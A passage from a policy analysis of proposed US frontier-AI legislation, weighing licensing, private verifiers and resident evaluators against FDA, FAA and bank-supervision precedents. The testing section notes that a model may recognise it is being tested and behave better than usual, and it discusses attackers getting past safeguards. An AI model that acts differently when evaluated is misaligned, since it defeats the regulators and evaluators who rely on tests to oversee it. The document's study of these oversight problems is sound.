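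All three bills leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Maloy, the only Republican behind any of them, praised the SAFE AI outline in November partly because it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Leaving those laws in place removes the objection that defeated the privacy bills, but it also removes the main thing industry wanted from a federal law.

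### An FDA for AI

OpenAI openly argued for licensing AI models before the political mood changed, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Supporters often call the idea an "FDA for AI," meaning a developer would have to prove a model safe before selling it.

Drug review works because the FDA knows what the product is, what result counts as success, and how to measure it. For a blood pressure pill, the product is a particular molecule at a particular dose, and pharmacies sell the same pill that was tested. Success is a fall in blood pressure that outweighs the side effects, and a trial measures it by comparing patients who get the pill with patients who get a placebo.

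A frontier model fits this poorly. The same weights can have very different abilities depending on the tools people connect to them. A model that fails to write a working attack in a conversation may succeed when another program lets it run its code and try a hundred times. A general-purpose model also has no single intended use, which is why chatbots fall outside the FDA's rules on medical devices. There is also no agreed endpoint, since "safe" might mean that the model cannot help with a cyberattack, that its filters stop it from doing so, or that it gives attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Commerce and Anthropic disagreed over Fable partly because they used different standards.

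Testing is also hard, as a calculation like the one for aircraft software shows. If evaluators make 3,000 attempts to get past a model's safeguards and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. If the public then makes a million similar attempts, as many as 1,000 could still work. Real attackers are more dangerous than this suggests, because they learn from each failure and share what works. Unlike a drug, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

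Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell found in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate the odds of some harms, risks may spread from one system to others, and many separate actors build and adapt a model. But they did not rule out approval. They thought governments could learn from other kinds of AI regulation and that better testing methods would remove some of the difficulties.

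*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues for stronger oversight because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and once a model is public its developer may be unable to prevent misuse or stop the model from spreading. The paper proposes safety standards, reporting to the government, and possibly licences. A defender of approval can also cite the FDA's history, in which the duty to prove that drugs work helped to create the methods for proving it. Congress first required that proof in 1962, and the FDA did not define an adequate trial in its regulations until 1970.

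That argument is persuasive about drugs, but an eight-year wait would span many generations of AI models. Carpenter and Ezell's objection about scattered developers looks weaker than it did in 2024, at least for the most capable closed models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, counts roughly five frontier laboratories. It suggests that with so few, the government might test models faster and more independently than a private testing industry that does not yet exist. The commentary also warns that approval before release will work only as well as CAISI's capacity allows, so the centre would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

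A workable version would probably look more like the FDA's treatment of software than its treatment of drugs. The regulator could review a model together with its safeguards and the tools the developer supplies. It could test the model for a few named dangers such as hacking, but it could not certify that the model was safe in general. It could also approve a plan for later updates, as the FDA does with change control plans.

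### Verifiers, licences and resident evaluators

The revised FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers without binding federal standards. Supporting the July version, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes private verification, said that the technology moves faster than any law and that a competitive market of verifiers could keep up (Capitol Releases). The bill would therefore avoid the problem the FDA had with its 1987 software policy, which went out of date while officials left it in place. But it resembles the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot, in which officials appraised companies without fixed criteria and got results too vague to use. It also resembles Facebook's 2011 privacy settlement, under which regular outside assessments did not prevent a second FTC case. Verifiers who compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists wants an independent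 clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, which would weaken that incentive.

Under the MONITOR Act, a new model would stay off the market until the regulator approved it, as commercial drones stayed on the ground until the FAA granted exemptions. Like the drone companies, developers would have a reason to give the regulator evidence and help write workable standards. In September 2026, Schiff favoured truly independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could impose them on every company (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

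The bill would also give the current informal reviews a legal basis, which a developer in Anthropic's position would probably welcome. The risk is delay, because the regulator would have the same incentive to be slow as the FAA has with learned software. This holds even though a handful of developers will not file thousands of applications, as drone operators did.

The SAFE AI draft most resembles bank supervision, in which examiners regularly inspect an institution's records. Its resident evaluators would directly address the problem that the developer controls the evidence. The bill would also avoid the trouble the FCC and FDA had in court, because Congress would have granted the power expressly. *LabMD* suggests that a court may refuse to enforce an order to maintain "meaningful human oversight" unless the order has specific terms, such as which decisions a person must approve.

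The greatest risk to SAFE is that Congress won't pass it, as happened with the VALID Act on laboratory tests, which also proposed a whole new system. SAFE's emergency power could also repeat the events of June 2026 if a Secretary used it without giving reasons. Jacobs's office says the power is targeted at serious and immediate dangers, and promises due process. A short deadline for publishing the reasons and a quick appeal would make that promise more credible.

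### Who would run the regulator

All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose Secretary the President can dismiss. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked officials at CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report informally to a White House office. After *Slaughter*, making the regulator an independent commission would no longer help much. Congress can better protect the policy by writing duties into the statute. A President can tell officials to use a discretionary power sparingly, but a developer's duty to report an incident within 72 hours stays in force until Congress repeals it, and states can keep enforcing their own laws.

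Any bill not passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the next one, but President Trump could veto a bill, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him in September as still opposed to regulation. In the earlier cases, Congress was most willing to confirm what an agency was already doing. That favors the MONITOR Act over SAFE, because officials already review models before release. But the framework for those reviews was still unpublished in mid-October. Lawmakers would find it easier to endorse the reviews, as they endorsed the FDA's change control plans, if they could see how the reviews work.
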